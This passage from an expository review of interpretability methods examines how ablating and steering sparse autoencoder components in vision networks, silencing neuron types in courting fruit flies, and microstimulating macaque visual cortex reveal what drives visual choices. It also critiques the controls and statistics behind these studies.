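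For each component, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most. In one test, Sharma blurred either the patch alone or the 3-by-3 block of patches around it. In another, Sharma removed the component from all 49 locations. The table shows how far the network's raw score for the right family fell on average, and how often the network's answer changed.

| Intervention | Fall in score | Answers changed |
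|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 block | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Remove the component | 0.10 | 0% |
| Remove a random component | 0.00 | 0% |

Sharma concludes that the components point to regions that matter, but that the network spreads its evidence over many components. This is plausible, though blurring a region weakens everything the network could learn from it, while the ablation removes only one component out of thousands. The ablations did change the score slightly, which a count of changed answers would have missed.

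Both random controls are easy to beat. A random patch may show sky or tarmac instead of the aircraft. A random component is probably inactive in the picture, so removing it has no effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, uses a better control, comparing each ablation with 20 ablations of other components that are active about as often and as strongly. In one task, removing nine selected components cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while the matched controls left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

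Matching matters most when researchers select components by their activity. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that setting CLIP's most active components to zero sharply reduces its accuracy. But these components carry much of the network's activity, so removing them should cause a large drop whatever they represent.

### Removing written words from CLIP

Ablating a group of components can reveal a dependence that single ablations miss. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used group ablation to study a known weakness of CLIP, which may label a picture of something else "tiger" if the word "tiger" is written on it. They added words to photographs, looked for components that became more active, and included others with similar directions. They then set these components to zero, 495 of the sparse autoencoder's 49,152.

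On three sets of pictures with misleading words, CLIP's accuracy rose from 66 to 72, from 63 to 67, and from 54 to 79 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Many wrong answers therefore depended on activity in these components, but most correct answers did not.

Their evidence on hair colour is weaker. CLIP's accuracy in classifying celebrities as male or female varied across combinations of gender and hair colour. In the best of 12 layers, removing components that respond to blond hair raised accuracy in the worst group from 77.8 to 81.1 per cent. The reported percentages are consistent with a group of 180 pictures, which would make the gain six pictures. Removing the original network's neurons instead raised accuracy to 78.9 per cent at most.

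Joseph and colleagues also steered CLIP with 12,000 components of a late layer, one at a time. They set each component to a high strength across the whole image and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted among 5,000 words. Their score is 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 1/*n* if it spreads evenly over *n* words. About 11 per cent of the components scored above 0.1, and around 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

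Steering with SAE components reached about 550 words, compared with about 50 for single neurons, because the SAE has 64 times as many components as the layer has neurons. The score doesn't measure whether a component has one meaning, since two related words get the same score as an unrelated pair like "carrot" and "organization".

### How an intervention can mislead

An ablation may have no effect because other units carry the same information. Suppose two units both signal an outline, and the next layer uses whichever signal is stronger. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, and only switching off both shows that the network relies on the outline. So when ablating one component has no effect, that is weak evidence that its feature doesn't matter.

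Steering can have the opposite problem of exaggerating a component's importance. Suppose a component has a weight of 0.05 in the choice and its strength never exceeds 2 for any natural image. It can then add at most 0.1 to a utility, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 52.5. At a strength of 150, the maximum that Joseph and colleagues used, the same component would add 7.5 and raise the probability to 99.9 per cent. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the strength within the range that real images produce, or by swapping activity between images. Even then, a combination of ordinary values may be unnatural if no image produces them together.

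A push in the wrong direction can also hide an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a component pointed exactly opposite to the feature it matched. Steering it "on" pushed the output below zero, where the model cuts it off, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Pushing in both directions would have revealed the error.

Labels based on the few patches that activate a component most can also be wrong or too simple, as some of the labels for VGG-16's dimensions were. The top 50 patches for Sharma's rear-landing-gear component all came from Boeing 737s, and some showed the engine region instead. Removing the component might test the network's use of landing gear, engines, or something else about the 737.

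A component may also be partly a product of how the SAE happened to train. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on the same activity from different random starting values. Li matched each component in one SAE with the most similar available direction in another, ablated each in turn, and compared the changes in the network's output. If the first ablation changes the output by δ and the second by δ′, the error is

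$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

Depending on the network, the layer and the number of components, 12, 41 or 70 per cent of pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement isn't due to chance. Similar directions weren't enough to pass, since 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matched directions failed in the setting with the lowest rate. Fitting a weighted combination of all the second SAE's components raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560, so the second SAE usually hadn't just divided the first one's component among several of its own.

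Someone who repeats an ablation with a new SAE may therefore find a component with the same label but a different effect. That wouldn't invalidate the first ablation, because removing a direction has a real effect on the network whichever SAE found it. Li compared outputs rather than choices, so small differences in output might not change the network's answers.

### Silencing neurons in courting flies

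In animals, researchers can sometimes switch off a whole type of neuron genetically. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, did this in male fruit flies, which court a female by chasing her and vibrating a wing to sing. Much of what a fly sees reaches its central brain through visual projection neurons, and the researchers studied a group of these with 57 known types. They silenced 23 types or pairs of types, a different one in each group of males, and recorded 459 male-female pairs during courtship, including 75 in which the male had no neurons silenced.

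Male flies without working LC10a neurons often failed to start a chase. Silencing LC6 or LC26 made males chase more persistently, so these neurons may normally make them less persistent. Silencing any single type affected courtship less than blindness does, which suggests that several types work together. Silencing every combination in real flies wasn't practical, so the researchers fitted a network in which they could silence any combination.

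### Knockout training

Their method, knockout training, fits a network to the behaviour of normal and silenced flies together:

1. The researchers reconstructed what the male saw from the positions of the two flies. Each input is a series of ten simple grey images of the female, covering about a third of a second.
2. The first part of the network reduces the images to 23 numbers, one for each silenced type. The second part uses only these 23 units to predict the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds and the probability of three kinds of song.
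3. Before training, the researchers arbitrarily assigned each unit to one type of neuron.
4. For each example from a silenced male, they set the matching unit to zero, then adjusted the weights to predict what he did. For an unsilenced male, all the units stayed on.
5. They repeated this on about 11.6 million examples, with equal numbers from each group in every batch.

This can give a unit the right role. For example, suppose only LPLC1 neurons signal the female's size. Normal males adjust their speed to her size, but males with silenced LPLC1 neurons don't. To predict both groups' behavior, the network must represent size in the LPLC1 unit. If another unit also represented size, the network would wrongly predict that the silenced males still adjust their speed. The method can't work out what a neuron type responds to if silencing it doesn't visibly change behavior.

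The network predicted movement and song on three-second stretches of behaviour that were left out of training. It also predicted how average behaviour differed between the silenced groups. But the training data included examples from every silenced type, so these results don't show whether the network can predict the effects of a new silencing. Leaving a type out of training wouldn't test this, because no unit would then correspond to that type. Researchers would have to silence two known types together in new flies and compare the flies' behaviour with the network's predictions when both units are off.

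Recordings from neurons provided a more independent test, because the network had never trained on such data. Cowley and colleagues measured the activity of five types of neuron while males watched moving spots and a drawn female. For the drawn female, the unit assigned to each type explained on average about 35 per cent of the repeatable variance in that type's responses. Networks trained with random units switched off, or with none switched off, explained less. A weighted mixture of all 23 units, fitted to each type, explained about 65 per cent. Knockout training had therefore only partly matched the units to the neuron types, since some of the information about each type was in the wrong unit.

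### Testing combinations in the fitted network

Switching off one unit at a time made little difference to the network's predictions, so the researchers removed units cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose loss harmed the predictions least. They held the removed units at their average activity instead of zero, because zero can be far from a unit's normal range.

In one test, only the size of the drawn female changed. Switching off ten units together did not affect the predicted forward speed, but restoring them and switching off the other 13 changed it greatly. In the network, the 13 units together were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the response. Most units also responded to a mixture of the female's size, position and rotation, so calling one a "size neuron" would be misleading.

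These combinations are still predictions about real flies. They come from the best of ten training runs, although all ten supported the general conclusion that courtship needs many types. *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements* offers some support from experiments on flies. Males apparently use the female's eyes to tell her front from her back, and their response seems to depend on several populations of these neurons.

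Free courtship also has a drawback, because a male with silenced neurons may see different things than other males do. For example, a male without working LC9 neurons spends much less time near the female. Cowley and colleagues suggest using virtual reality or robotic females to show all males the same images.

### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey's brain

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used a network to plan an intervention in the brain, then carried it out. Two macaques had grids of electrodes in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition. In each trial, a monkey saw an image for a fifth of a second, then chose which of two other images was more like it. In half the trials, a weak current through one electrode activated nearby neurons. This is a form of steering, meant to push the monkey's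 choices towards one of the two images.

The researchers chose the electrodes and images by first simulating the task in a network whose units lie on a sheet, with similar units close together. They recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 generated images and used these responses to match the electrodes to places on the sheet. For each electrode, they generated sequences of seven images designed to change its activity steadily. In the simulation, the current raised activity most at the electrode and less with distance, and the network chose whichever end of the sequence produced activity more like the sample's. The researchers then tested the monkeys with the electrodes and sequences that had the largest predicted shifts.

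| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured shifts | 0.58 and 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Average shift in the monkeys' choices | Not significant | Significant (*p* = 0.043) |

In the second experiment, the average shift was 0.67 times the standard deviation of the shifts (Cohen's *d*). That is a moderate effect, but its *p*-value is only just below 0.05.

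Each experiment produced only one of the two results that the method needs. In the first, the network predicted which combinations would work better, but stimulation had no reliable effect on average. In the second, stimulation shifted choices, but the network didn't predict where the shift would be largest. The *p*-values suggest about 15 and 19 combinations in the first experiment and perhaps a dozen in the second. With a dozen, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the second experiment doesn't rule out a correlation like those in the first. Declining signal quality prevented further tests and kept the second monkey out of the second experiment.

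Mehrer and colleagues also didn't test stimulation at randomly chosen electrodes with randomly chosen images, so other electrodes might have shifted choices just as much. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that stimulation can influence visual choices than that the network chose the right places to stimulate. Each sequence changed many properties of an image at once, so even a reliable shift in choices would not identify a feature that people could name.

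### What researchers can do with human choices

Similar interventions in people are rare and usually depend on medical treatment. Mehrer and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which a patient with epilepsy had 188 electrodes on the brain to locate the source of the seizures. Stimulating a region that responds to faces made the patient see faces over whatever else was in view, and stimulating sites that respond to colour made the patient see rainbows. Activity in these areas was therefore enough to change what the patient saw, but the case doesn't show that any ordinary choice, such as between two chairs, depends on that activity.

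In most studies of human choices, researchers can therefore ablate or steer only the fitted model. If removing a texture component changes a network's predictions about chairs, the network relies on that component, but people may not rely on texture at all. When an AI model made the choices, researchers can intervene in that model directly if they have access to its internal activity. If they can only send images and text to a commercial VLM, they can intervene only in the fitted model, as in most studies of people.

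Ablating part of the fitted model can still help researchers design an experiment on people. They can search for new pairs of chairs for which the intact and ablated networks predict different choices, and ask people to choose. If people choose as the ablated network predicts, they probably don't use the component's information as the intact network does. If they choose as the intact network predicts, the evidence that they use texture is weaker, because the component may represent something correlated with texture, such as the price of the fabric. The researchers would then have to change a chair's texture while keeping its shape, colour and apparent quality the same, and see whether people still choose it.
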